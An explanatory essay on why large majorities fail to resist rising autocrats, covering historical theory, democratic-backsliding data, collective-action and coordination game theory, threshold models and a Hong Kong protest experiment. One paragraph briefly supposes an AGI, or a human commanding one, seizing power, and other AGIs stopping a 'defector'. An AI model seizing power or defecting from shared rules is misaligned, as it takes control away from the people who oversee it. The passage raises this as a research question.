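# Why dispersed majorities fail to stop rising autocrats

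## The puzzle of a ruler outnumbered by the ruled

Autocracy is rule by one person or a small group whom the rest of the population has no regular way to remove. Every autocrat depends on soldiers to carry out orders, clerks to collect taxes, and a public that mostly goes along. These people outnumber the autocrat by thousands or millions to one, and the rule would end if enough of them refused to cooperate at the same time. Political theorists and economists have long tried to explain why this so often doesn't happen. Much of their work concerns the period before an autocracy is established, when a *rising autocrat* faces a *dispersed majority*. A rising autocrat is a person or group gaining power beyond the reach of the checks that could still remove them. A dispersed majority is a large number of people who together could stop the autocrat but have no standing organisation that lets them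 act as one.

### Obedience and opinion

The classic statement of the puzzle is *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550 by Étienne de La Boétie, a French judge and friend of the essayist Montaigne. La Boétie asked what to call it when a vast number of people put up with plunder and cruelty that no invading army had brought upon them. The work was too radical to print in his lifetime, so readers passed copies around privately. Radicals took it up again during the French Revolution.

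La Boétie gave more than one explanation for why people obey a tyrant. They submit at first because they are forced to, he wrote, but later generations have never known anything else and do willingly what their predecessors did under compulsion. Tyrants reinforce this habit by training the common people to adore them. But he found "the mainspring and the secret of domination" in a large network of people who profit from the tyranny and so have an interest in keeping it going, not in the guards and sentries. The 2008 edition, *The Politics of Obedience*, summarises his remedy as refusal rather than violence, because tyrants fall when the people withdraw their support.

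Habit explains the survival of an old tyranny much better than that of a new one, whose subjects can remember voting a government out. The advice to "withdraw your support" also addresses a multitude that has no way to act on it as a group. Each reader can only decide individually, and a ruler can easily arrest one person who refuses.

Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that nothing was more surprising than the ease with which the few govern the many. Because force is always on the side of the governed, he reasoned, rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this to despots and military regimes as well as free governments. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion. Hume argued that a tyrant's bodily strength does not reach far, and that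 the rest of his power depends on either what each person thinks or what each presumes the others think. It follows that a population could obey a man whom nearly everyone detests, as long as each person believes the others are loyal.

### How autocrats now come to power

La Boétie and Hume wrote mainly about rulers already in place. A rising autocrat today often starts inside a democracy and can end it in several ways. In a coup, soldiers or other armed insiders seize the government illegally. In a self-coup (often called by its Spanish name, *autogolpe*), a leader who came to office lawfully suddenly suspends parliament or elections, often by claiming emergency powers. Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992, as did Hitler with the Enabling Act of 1933. In a gradual takeover, an elected leader keeps parliament and elections but weakens the courts, the press and the election authorities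 one step at a time. Scholars call this "executive aggrandizement". The broader term *democratic backsliding* refers to the step-by-step weakening of a democracy's checks, usually by its elected government.

Gradual takeover is now the most common route to autocracy. *A third wave of autocratization is here* (Lührmann and Lindberg 2019) examined 75 episodes between 1900 and 2017 in which a democracy lost a substantial part of its democratic quality. Of the 28 episodes before 1994, 39 per cent were coups or similar illegal seizures, 32 per cent were self-coups and 29 per cent were foreign invasions. Of the 47 since then, 33 (70 per cent) were gradual erosion, which the paper did not find in any of the earlier episodes. *Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik 2019) found a similar pattern in different data. Among the 197 occasions between 1973 and 2018 when the American watchdog Freedom House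 downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free, it counted 88 takeovers by elected executives and 46 military coups. By Svolik's count, executive takeovers have made up four in every five breakdowns since the 2000s.

Newer figures come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025, home to 41 per cent of the world's population, and only 18 that were becoming more democratic. A country is counted as becoming more autocratic when yearly falls in its electoral democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1. The count peaked at 50 in 2021. The drop since then is weak evidence of improvement, because a country also leaves the list once its autocrat has finished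 dismantling democracy, as happened in Russia and Türkiye.

Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those are no longer democracies. Eight of the 13 that survive joined the list only this year or last, so it is too early to conclude much from their survival. These counts depend on expert judgment, and some countries are close to the dividing lines, but Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) also finds a decline in global freedom, for the twentieth consecutive year.

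Soldiers still seize power, as they did in Myanmar in 2021, Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023, and coups still produce the steepest declines in democracy. Nord and colleagues describe the 2025 decline in US democracy as unusually fast for an elected government, since other countries in the present wave typically took about a decade to fall as far. But they also find six larger one-year drops since 2000, five of them after military coups.

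How an autocrat comes to power affects who makes up the majority that could stop him. A junta has to subdue a population that never chose it, whereas an elected leader begins with enough votes to win and may keep them. Svolik points out that Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey typically led their main rivals by double digits, even after allowing for some manipulation. The dispersed majority may at first share an interest in stopping such a leader but not a wish to do so, because it includes many of his own voters. They too stand to lose the means of removing him later.

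### Two reasons to stay home

Even when most people want the autocrat gone, they may not act. Game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) distinguishes two reasons for this.

In a simple example, two citizens, Ana and Ben, would both be better off without a rising autocrat. Each can protest or stay home. A protester loses 3, through lost wages and the risk of a beating. Each protester also weakens the autocrat somewhat, which is worth 2 to each citizen, whoever protests. Each cell of the table gives Ana's result first and Ben's second.

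| Public-goods game | Ben protests | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Ana protests | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Ana stays home | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben protests, Ana gets 1 by joining him (2 + 2 − 3) and 2 by staying home. If Ben stays home, she gets −1 by protesting alone and 0 by staying home too. Either way, she does better by 1 if she stays home, and the same is true for Ben. So both stay home and get 0, although protesting together would have given each 1.

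In this example, a weakened autocrat is a *public good*, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to produce it. People *free-ride* when they leave the sacrifice to others because they will share the benefit anyway. This problem remains in larger groups. In a city of a million people with the same payoffs, one person's protest would produce benefits of 2 million, but nobody would have a selfish reason to go because protesting would lower the protester's own payoff by 3 and raise it by only 2. Learning that Ben is brave and reliable would not change Ana's decision either. She will protest only if something shifts her own payoff by more than 1 in favor of going, such as a reward for turning up, a penalty for staying away, or a bad conscience.

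We now change one assumption, so that the autocrat falls only if both people protest. Each person still gains 4 if he falls and loses 3 by protesting.

| Coordination game | Ben protests | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Ana protests | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| Ana stays home | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If Ben protests, Ana wants to join him, because she gets 1 by joining and 0 by staying home. If he stays home, she wants to stay home too, because she would get −3 by protesting alone. This is a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person does better by acting only if enough others act too. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both protest and one in which both stay home, and Ana and Ben each prefer the first.

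If Ana and Ben stay home, it is because each doubts that the other will come, not because either is tempted to free-ride. If Ana thinks Ben will come with probability *p*, protesting is worth 4*p* − 3 to her on average, so she goes only if *p* is above three quarters. If each thinks the other is 70 per cent likely to come, both will stay home, even though both loathe the autocrat.

Self-interest prevents cooperation in the public-goods game, while mistrust prevents it in the coordination game, so a solution that works in one can fail in the other. If Ben made a believable promise to turn out, Ana would join him in the coordination game but still stay home in the public-goods game.

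Would-be resisters usually face both the fear of acting with too few others and the temptation to let others act for them. Suppose that a regime falls once 10,000 people fill a square. Someone who expects 500 stays away out of fear, and someone who expects 50,000 may also stay away because the crowd can succeed without him. One person tips the balance only if exactly 9,999 others come, and the economist Gordon Tullock argued that the chance of doing so is far too small to explain why anyone joins a revolution.

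Mistrust also depends on what people know about each other's knowledge. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose Ben tells a friend that he will march if Ana does, and the friend tells Ana without Ben knowing. Ana now knows that Ben is willing, but Ben doesn't know that she knows, so he may still doubt that she will come. Once she realises this, she has a reason to doubt him. If Ben had said it from a platform with Ana in the front row, each would have seen that the other knew she had heard. Common knowledge of people's willingness removes one good reason to expect others to stay home, but anyone who still expects that is right to stay home too.

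Newspapers, associations and public meetings do for millions of people what the platform does for Ana and Ben, and rising autocrats tend to restrict them early. Nord and colleagues find that government censorship of the media has worsened substantially in 32 of the 44 autocratizing countries, and repression of civil society organisations in 30. Governments also censor for other reasons, such as hiding scandals, so these figures are consistent with the coordination explanation but don't prove it.

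### What a successful check needs

Majorities sometimes stop a rising autocrat, but the record is poor. Of the gradual erosions of democracy that Lührmann and Lindberg identified, 23 had ended by 2017. Democracy broke down in 18 of these, and only five ended before it did.

A majority can stop a rising autocrat only if its members recognise the danger while it is still growing and want to stop it more than they want whatever the autocrat offers them. They must also expect enough others to act, and must act themselves before the autocrat is strong enough to beat them even if they all turn out.

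Each of the main explanations of failed resistance describes how one of these requirements goes unmet. Small legal steps make the danger hard to recognise. Partisan division makes people care more about their side winning than about a fair contest. The economist Timur Kuran studies how opponents of a regime who hide their views from the police also hide them from their neighbours, which leads people to misjudge how many others oppose it. Free-riding holds back people who see the danger, want it gone and believe that others will march. When judges, officials and generals give way early, everyone else has less time to resist.

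The losses also compound. If each of the four requirements held independently for 70 per cent of a population, only 24 per cent would meet all four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The requirements are surely not independent, since people who see the danger clearly probably also care more about stopping it. Still, each requirement can hold for a comfortable majority while only a minority takes to the streets.

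A military coup makes the danger obvious but leaves only hours or days to respond. A gradual takeover leaves years, but the extra time may not help. Orbán had governed for two terms before Freedom House lowered Hungary to Partly Free in 2019, and Erdoğan had led Turkey for more than a decade before it rated the country Not Free in 2018. Svolik observes that the opposition and the press in both countries had loudly criticised these leaders all along, and that voters had ample opportunity to remove them.

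People have begun to ask the same question about *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems able to do the intellectual work that people do. One fear is that a single AGI with bad aims, or a human in command of one, could seize power over everybody else. Some people hope to avoid having to trust any one system by spreading power among many *human-like AGIs*, hypothetical systems with learning methods and social drives modelled on those of the human brain. The hope is that if one became a *defector*, breaking the shared rules to gain power over the rest, the others would outnumber it and stop it. But La Boétie and Hume were puzzled that people submit to rulers they outnumber, so people who hope for this need some reason to think that AGIs would recognise the danger, trust one another and act in time more reliably than people do. AGIs might exchange information much faster,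 for instance, though a thousand copies of one system might also all miss the same warning sign.

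## Why each person leaves resistance to others

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. If three steelmakers want a tariff, one of them may gain enough from it to pay for the lobbying alone. But a million consumers who want the tariff gone would each gain only a little from its repeal, whether or not they campaigned for it, and one person's contribution would make no noticeable difference. Olson concluded that rational members of a large group will leave the work to others unless something besides the shared goal rewards them for helping or punishes them for staying out.

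Tullock's *The paradox of revolution* (1971) applied this reasoning to revolts. The fall of a bad government is a public good, but the government can punish individuals for taking part. According to a summary by the economics website Econlib (2011), anyone thinking of joining must weigh serious harm that he alone would suffer against benefits that hardly depend on whether he joins.

### The decision to join

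Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, set out a simplified version of Tullock's reasoning. Suppose that Ana is deciding whether to join a revolt. It may be strong enough to win without her, in which case she will enjoy the result anyway and joining only adds a cost. It may be so weak that it will lose even with her help, and then joining is again pure cost. She changes the result only if the two sides are so evenly matched that one more person decides it. When she weighs these possibilities by how likely she thinks each is, the benefit she would have received anyway cancels out. If Ana may also receive some private reward for taking part, she should join when

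*(change in the chance of success) × (value of success to her) + private rewards − private costs > 0*

The first part of this formula doesn't include the revolt's overall chance of success. If Ana is 95 per cent sure that the revolt will win, its benefits give her no more reason to join than if she is 5 per cent sure, as long as her presence changes neither figure. Her costs may differ, though, because a government that has fallen can't jail her. Apolte's version of the model, in *Gordon Tullock’s Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (2015), assumes that people risk punishment only if the government survives. A revolt that looks likely to win is therefore safer to join, even for someone who doesn't affect its chance of success.

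Suppose the autocrat's fall is worth 100,000 dollars to Ana, and her joining a march raises the chance of it by one in a million. Her expected gain is 10 cents. If marching carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a prison term that she would pay 50,000 dollars to avoid, her expected cost is 50 dollars, or 500 times the gain.

If she hated the autocrat twice as much, the gain would rise to 20 cents. Misery makes success more valuable, but each person's chance of affecting the result is so small that this adds almost nothing to the gain. Apolte therefore finds no consistent link, in Tullock's framework, between how badly a government treats its people and how likely they are to overthrow it.

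### Caring about other people

Many people who risk prison for a political cause say they are doing it for their country or their children. Tullock thought such motives made little difference, because the common good would still carry "very slight weight" for anyone realistic about his own influence. The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Allen Buchanan made similar arguments. Kavka imagined a population of perfect utilitarians, who count everyone's welfare equally, and concluded that even they would usually stay home, because each would have so little chance of changing the outcome.

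Tännsjö (2007), in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, replies that all of them got the mathematics wrong. A tiny chance of affecting the result can be worth taking if the result affects enough people, just as voting can be worthwhile even though one vote will almost certainly not decide the election.

The example above supports his argument. Suppose that 10 million people would each gain a benefit worth 100,000 dollars from the autocrat's fall, and that Ana cares about each stranger's gain 1 per cent as much as her own. Each stranger's gain is then worth 1,000 dollars to her, and everyone's together is worth 10 billion. A one-in-a-million effect on the result is now worth 10,000 dollars to her rather than 10 cents, so she would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of the prison term. At the original risk of one in a thousand, she would break even if she cared about each stranger's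 gain only 1/20,000 as much as her own.

The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure. If Ana's chance of making a difference were one in 10 billion, her concern for others would be worth 1 dollar, and she would stay home. Her chance could easily be that small if the regime was sure to survive any crowd under 100,000 and everybody expected about 5,000 people. Tännsjö's argument therefore works only if the chance of making a difference shrinks no faster than the number of beneficiaries grows.

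In *Protest Puzzles*, the economist Shadmehr gives conditions under which this holds. In his model, each citizen knows what protesting would cost her and treats it as a clue to what it would cost others. A citizen who is exactly undecided then considers every possible turnout equally likely, from nobody to everybody. With 10 million others, her chance of deciding the outcome is about one in 10 million. For Ana, that makes protesting worth about 1,000 dollars. In a country ten times as large, the chance is a tenth as big but ten times as many people benefit, so protesting is still worth about 1,000 dollars. Some people would therefore join a revolt in a society of any size, even though protesting has real costs for them.

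Shadmehr's model treats every turnout as equally likely, which is a strong assumption. Someone who has watched ten small marches fail has good reason to expect the eleventh to be small too, and her chance of deciding the outcome may then be far lower than in the model.

Tännsjö also argues that the decision to resist depends on how much influence people believe they have, which may be greater than Tullock supposed. Voters all do the same thing, but a revolt needs people for many different jobs, and few others may be able to run a printing press. A person may also see herself as vital to a small group, the group as vital to her region, and the region as vital to the country. Courtois and colleagues cite studies of the demonstration in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, shortly before the East German regime collapsed, which found that citizens believed their participation could have a significant impact.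 They may well have overestimated their influence, but a mistaken belief can get people onto the street as well as an accurate one can.

Tännsjö concludes that concern for the common good removes the paradox, but he doesn't expect revolutions to be frequent. Purely selfish people still won't take part. He argues that others become willing to act together when they believe that the oppression won't end by itself, that they could end it collectively, that they have little hope of joining the rulers individually, and that they belong with the oppressed group as a whole. He draws these conditions mainly from reviews of social psychology research, much of it on small-scale dilemmas rather than revolutions.

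A competent ruler can undermine most of the conditions that lead people to resist together. He can promote talented people from the majority, so that the ambitious seek promotion instead of freedom from his rule. He can set regions or castes against one another, so that each person cares about the freedom of fewer others. He can harshly punish early attempts at organising to make resistance seem hopeless, and use secret police to make talking dangerous. Talking matters because, in experiments, people cooperate much more when they can make promises to each other, even when nothing forces them to keep their word.

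### Private reasons to take part

Olson's solution was the *selective incentive*, a reward only for those who take part or a penalty only for those who don't. A union that offers cheap insurance only to its members gives workers a reason to join even if one more member hardly affects its bargaining power. In the participation formula, a selective incentive changes the private rewards or costs, which don't shrink as the group grows.

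The political scientist Samuel Popkin used this idea in 1979 to explain why Vietnamese peasants joined religious movements and the Viet Minh, the communist-led organisation that fought French colonial rule. As Courtois and colleagues recount, the movements' local leaders represented peasants in court against landlords, helped them deal with officials and worked to lower their rents, but they did this only for peasants who joined. Popkin also compared two famines in the same provinces. A famine around 1900 killed 30,000 people without causing widespread protest. Peasants revolted during a less severe famine in 1930 and 1931, when more than 300 Communists were active there.

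The comparison is good evidence that hunger alone doesn't produce a revolt. It is weaker evidence for selective incentives, because organisers also help people communicate and coordinate. The Viet Minh later ran literacy classes and returned communal land to whole villages, which benefited peasants who never fought. Courtois and colleagues think these public benefits mattered at least as much as the private ones.

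Selective incentives also don't explain who organises the first group. Somebody has to raise money, agree on a strategy and face the police before there are rewards to hand out, and that person has the same reason as everyone else to leave it to others. Courtois and colleagues call this the "first-mover paradox" and find it unsolved in much of the literature. Rulers face it less because they already have a treasury and a police force. Tännsjö points out that they can reward people for staying away from a revolt as well as punish those who join.

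Tullock thought that most first movers expected a position in the next government. This would explain why so many of the people who overthrow governments are insiders, since a general or minister is well placed both to remove the ruler and to replace him. Apolte describes the core of Tullock's theory as the claim that a dictator has most to fear from the small circle around him, and that coups are the norm. According to Econlib, the same pattern appeared in Tunisia in January 2011, when Mohamed Ghannouchi, who had served the ousted president for almost 20 years, began forming the new government. But the hope of office can't explain the crowds who had filled Tunisia's streets, because no government has enough positions for so many people. It is also a poor safeguard against autocracy, since the insiders with the most to gain from removing a rising autocrat may want his powers for themselves.

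Some leaders probably want prestige more than office, and others seem to expect neither. In January 1917 Lenin told young workers in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, though he was in power before the year ended. Courtois and colleagues take the remark as a sign that he wasn't seeking personal gain. But a speech meant to inspire young people is weak evidence of a leader's motives, and Lenin already had some standing in his movement.

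Ordinary participants may enjoy taking part. Tullock allowed for an "entertainment value of participation" but doubted that people would run severe risks for fun. The economist Albert Hirschman went further, arguing that people can experience the struggle itself as a benefit, so that effort adds to the value of the goal instead of subtracting from it. Apolte criticises Tullock for overlooking what can happen when protesting involves little effort or risk. Many people may then turn out just to express themselves, and their growing numbers can bring down a ruler even though none of them expected to make a difference. Enjoyment explains festive crowds better than it explains why people face gunfire or why those who would have enjoyed protesting last year waited until now.

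Moral duty can motivate people even when the risk is much higher. Elisabeth Wood found that some peasants in El Salvador supported the rebels out of outrage at the government's violence, and valued their defiance whether or not it helped the rebels win. Leslie Anderson studied six villages in Nicaragua and Costa Rica and found that both economic and moral concerns helped explain peasants' political action, with stronger statistical evidence for the moral ones. Unlike Tännsjö's concern for results, this kind of duty doesn't depend on the chance of affecting the outcome. Kuran later added a related motive to Tullock's model, the satisfaction of being true to one's beliefs. But a sense of duty also needs explaining, especially when it spreads quickly through a population that had put up with the same treatment for years.

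The political theorist Brian Barry saw a danger in adding motives like these. If every reason for joining counts as a selective incentive, researchers can say the incentives must have been large enough whenever people revolt, and too small whenever they don't. The theory would then be consistent with either outcome, so it couldn't predict which one to expect. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the rewards separately from the decision to join, as Anderson did by asking villagers about their concerns.

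Small groups offer a more concrete solution because their members can watch each other. If Ana has agreed to march with nine friends, they will notice her absence. Losing their respect might matter more to her than the 50 dollars of expected cost in the earlier example. Olson thought social pressure works only in groups small enough for members to meet face to face. In *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), the political scientist Mark Lichbach sorted about twenty proposed solutions into four families, which he called market, community, contract and hierarchy. Friends who promise to march and hold each other to it rely on both community and contract.

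Such groups can explain why people arrive at protests together, but a group of ten can't defeat an autocrat. Thousands of groups would have to act at once, and each could leave the job to the rest, just as individuals do. Tännsjö also cites research in which tight subgroups made cooperation across a larger group harder. Popkin described how leaders can reduce the problem by dividing a large goal into small tasks that are all necessary and giving each one to a particular person or group. Nobody can then assume that someone else will do their task. This works for running a clandestine newspaper or blocking a particular bridge, but it is harder to apply to a march, because marchers are largely interchangeable.

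### An experiment in Hong Kong

If people stay away from a protest because they expect others to resist for them, then learning that more people will turn up should make them less likely to go. Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* when other people's participation makes each person less willing to join, and *strategic complements* when it makes each person more willing. Most recent models assume that decisions to protest are strategic complements.

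In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in Hong Kong in 2016. Every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China, supporters of democracy held a protest march. After about 500,000 people marched in 2003, the government withdrew a national security bill. The 2016 march had the smaller aims of denouncing alleged corruption by Hong Kong's chief executive and winning support for democratic parties before an election.

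The researchers emailed all undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong completed all three parts of the study. A week before the march, the students reported whether they planned to go and guessed how many of the other participants planned to go and how many actually would. The researchers paid a small bonus for accurate guesses to encourage careful thought. About 17 per cent of participants planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure and reminded them of their own guess. They then asked everyone to guess the turnout again. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone.

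The same message raised expectations among students who had guessed too low and lowered them among students who had guessed too high.

| | Had guessed too low | Had guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the message on expected turnout | +4.5 points | −9.5 points |
| Marched without the message | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Marched after the message | 1.4% | 7.3% |

In both groups, students' turnout moved in the opposite direction to their expectations of others' turnout. Students who learned that more of the others planned to march became less likely to march themselves.

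But these percentages are based on very few marchers, only 37 of the 1,234 students. Among students who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who got the message marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not get it. Among those who had guessed too low, 8 of the 585 who got the message marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who did not get it. The second difference is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and would have vanished if six fewer of those 288 students had marched. The evidence is stronger when the researchers combine the two groups, but the experiment better supports the claim that people are more likely to march when they expect fewer others to than the claim that they are less likely to march when they expect more.

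The researchers also had to rely on what students told them. To check for dishonesty, they asked some students about sensitive opinions directly and others through a method that hid individual answers. Students reported about the same support for independence under both methods, but many hid their support for political violence when asked directly. Marching peacefully was much less sensitive than either. If students had wanted to please the researchers or follow the crowd, they would probably have reported marching more after hearing that it was popular. Instead, they reported marching less.

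Free-riding is only one possible explanation. The students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, so some may have avoided a big crowd because it seemed dangerous. Others may have wanted to show their commitment, which is easier in a small protest. Some students marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought, and their friends had more extreme views than other marchers' friends did, which is consistent with this motive. Among students with the same politics, the more public-spirited were more likely to march, so there is some evidence for free-riding too.

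Cantoni and colleagues don't claim that all protests work this way. Hong Kong's government still protected the right to assemble in 2016, and the march was one of a long series, so someone who missed it could go the next year. They expect people to be more eager to join a large crowd when a single protest will either bring down a dictator or get the movement crushed.

### Modest goals and large ones

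Shadmehr developed his model partly to explain the Hong Kong result. He argues that both forces are always present and that the size of the crowd a protest needs determines which is stronger. To see why, suppose ten people each come independently of the others, and the protest succeeds if at least three come or, for a harder goal, at least eight. The table gives the chance that the decision of Ana, one of the ten, settles the result.

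| Chance that each of the other nine comes | Three needed | Eight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 30% |

If three people are enough for a protest to succeed, Ana's presence matters most when the others are fairly unlikely to come. As they become more likely to come, she can increasingly leave the protest to them, so the problem is mainly free-riding. If the protest needs eight people, her presence is almost certainly wasted when the others are unlikely to come, and she has more reason to go as they become more likely to. The problem is then mainly coordination.

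Shadmehr counts the Hong Kong march as a case with easier goals, since the marchers aimed to embarrass an official, help some candidates and keep a movement alive. He contrasts it with the protests before the Iranian Revolution of 1979, when protesters aimed to topple a strong regime. His account fits the experiment's result, but he built the model with that result in mind, and a single march can't test whether the effect reverses for larger goals.

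The dividing line is also hard to locate. If the burden of protesting varies from person to person along a bell curve, the model puts the line at half of all citizens. Hardly any revolution has brought half a country onto the streets, so the model, taken literally, would make nearly every revolution a free-riding problem. It is more plausible if it covers only people who would consider protesting.

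One surprising result is that a weak regime can sometimes be safer than a stronger one. When a small crowd could bring a government down, everyone may expect others to do it, so too few turn up. If the government becomes somewhat stronger, more people may think they are needed, and under some conditions the larger turnout outweighs the government's added strength.

Shadmehr's reasoning suggests why an autocrat might escape resistance throughout his rise, although Shadmehr doesn't model a ruler who gains strength over time. While the autocrat is still weak, a modest protest or a few lawsuits could stop him, and each citizen can reasonably suppose that somebody else will act. By the time he controls the courts and the police, only an enormous crowd could stop him, and the same citizens stay home because they doubt that enough others will come.

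## Why people willing to resist still wait for one another

Selective incentives, which reward only those who take part, would end free-riding if they were large enough. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, assumes that part of the value of a new government goes only to those who helped bring it about, as privileges or as the satisfaction of having taken part. If these rewards outweigh the costs, people will join any revolt they are confident will win. But they may all still stay home because each doubts that enough others will join.

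### One missing person

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) assigns each member of a crowd a *threshold*, the share of the others who must already be acting before that person joins. In a riot, people with a threshold of zero will act alone, while cautious people may wait until 80 or 90 per cent of the crowd is rioting, partly because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

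If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, all of them will end up rioting. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Two people are now rioting, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins them, and so on. This is a *cascade*, in which each person who joins brings the number of rioters up to the next person's threshold. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one person would break a window, nobody would join, and the riot would end.

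The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker in the other. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does. A quiet square is therefore poor evidence that people support their ruler.

The example is unusually fragile because the cascade needs somebody at every threshold. But Granovetter also found a sudden jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, a measure of spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Once the standard deviation passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

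Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose that every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a large city, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14 per cent will contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. At most one person therefore riots in just over half of the crowds. Friendships can also start or stop a cascade. If friends count double, someone with a threshold of 50 per cent will join when only 48 of 100 people are rioting, as long as 15 of her 20 friends are among them.

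Granovetter assumed that people never act until the crowd reaches their threshold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who occasionally act early or hold back. Someone whose threshold is 10 points above the current turnout has about a 12 per cent chance of joining at each step, and someone 30 points above it almost never joins. These lapses made crowds more predictable. When Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 crowds from Granovetter's bell curve at its tipping point, about a quarter of those with strict thresholds rioted almost in full and the rest stalled. With occasional lapses, practically all of the crowds reached full participation within 25 steps, because someone eventually joined early and raised turnout enough for others to follow. Crowds of 1,000 took only about 10 steps, while crowds of ten remained unpredictable.

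An impulsive person matters most in a group whose members all have a threshold of 1. Each of them is eager to act once one other person has, but if they all kept strictly to that threshold, no one would ever act first. Large groups are more likely to include someone impulsive enough to do so.

This helps a dispersed majority only if it has time to wait for its impulsive members to act. The simulated crowds can stay in the square as long as they need to, and nobody arrests the person who acts early. Police could keep the gap open by removing each first mover before others notice. Thresholds are also hard to observe in advance, and Kuran later used this difficulty to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise.

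### Deciding without seeing the crowd

Unlike people in Granovetter's square, someone deciding tonight whether to march tomorrow can't see who has already acted, and she may also be unsure how strong the regime is. Economists study such decisions with a *global game*, a coordination game in which each person has slightly different private information about something that matters to all of them. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) surveys its uses for bank runs and currency crises. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) presents a version that also covers revolts against a dictator.

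In this version, a regime of strength θ falls if at least that share of the population attacks it. If θ is 0.4, the regime falls when at least 40 per cent of people join. Someone who joins loses *c* whether or not the regime falls, and gains 1 if it does. Someone who stays home gains nothing either way, so nobody can free-ride. A person should join if she thinks the chance of success is at least *c*, so if *c* is 0.7 she needs to be at least 70 per cent confident.

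If the regime's strength, θ, were common knowledge, any regime with θ between 0 and 1 could fall or survive, depending on what people expected of each other, as with Ana and Ben in the coordination game.

Now suppose that each person's only information about the regime's strength, θ, is her own estimate, based perhaps on rumours or on what a cousin in the army tells her. These estimates are right on average, but each is a little off. The outcome then follows in four steps.

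1. People with lower readings are more willing to join, so there is some cutoff *k* below which people join and above which they stay home.
2. The stronger the regime, the fewer people get readings below *k*. At some strength *t*, the share who join is exactly *t*, which is just enough to win. Weaker regimes fall and stronger ones survive.
3. Suppose that Ana's reading is exactly *k*. The regime is stronger than *t*, and so survives, only if the error in her reading is less than *k* − *t*. When a regime's strength is *t*, the people who join are those whose errors are less than *k* − *t*, and by step 2 they make up a share *t* of the population. Ana has no reason to think her own error is unusual, so she puts the chance that the regime survives at *t* and the chance that it falls at 1 − *t*.
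4. Ana is on the borderline between joining and staying home, so the chance of success must be exactly *c*. Therefore 1 − *t* = *c*, and *t* = 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 0.7, revolts succeed only against regimes with a strength of 0.3 or less. Every regime with a strength between 0.3 and 1 survives, although united action would topple it. The table shows how many people join if the errors in their readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which puts the cutoff at a reading of about 27 per cent.

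| Share needed to topple the regime | Share who join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | Falls |
| 25% | 68% | Falls |
| 30% | 30% | Just falls |
| 35% | 6% | Survives |
| 40% | 0.6% | Survives |

When the revolt needs 35 per cent of the population to succeed, about 95 per cent of people have readings of that threshold between 25 and 45 per cent. Nearly everyone therefore has good reason to think that half the population would be enough, but only 6 per cent turn out.

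Someone whose reading suggests that the revolt needs about 95 per cent of the population knows that many others have readings near or above 100 per cent and will stay home because they think it is hopeless. The revolt can't win without them, so she stays home too. Someone with a reading of 90 per cent can foresee this and knows he can't count on her, and the same reasoning continues down to the cutoff. A similar chain runs upwards from people who think the regime is collapsing by itself. They will join whatever others do, which encourages people with slightly higher readings to join too. Private uncertainty therefore saves regimes above the tipping point but brings down those below it, which might otherwise have survived because everyone expected others to stay home.

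More accurate readings wouldn't help the opposition, because the tipping point would stay at 0.3 and turnout would just drop more sharply around it. Harsher penalties for joining would help the regime. If the threat of longer prison terms raises *c* from 0.7 to 0.8, the tipping point falls to 0.2, and regimes between 0.2 and 0.3 become safe without having to jail anyone.

Few people would work through such a chain of reasoning, but Morris and Shin point out that they don't need to. They would reach the same decision by treating every level of turnout as equally likely, as the undecided citizen in Shadmehr's model does, and then choosing their best option.

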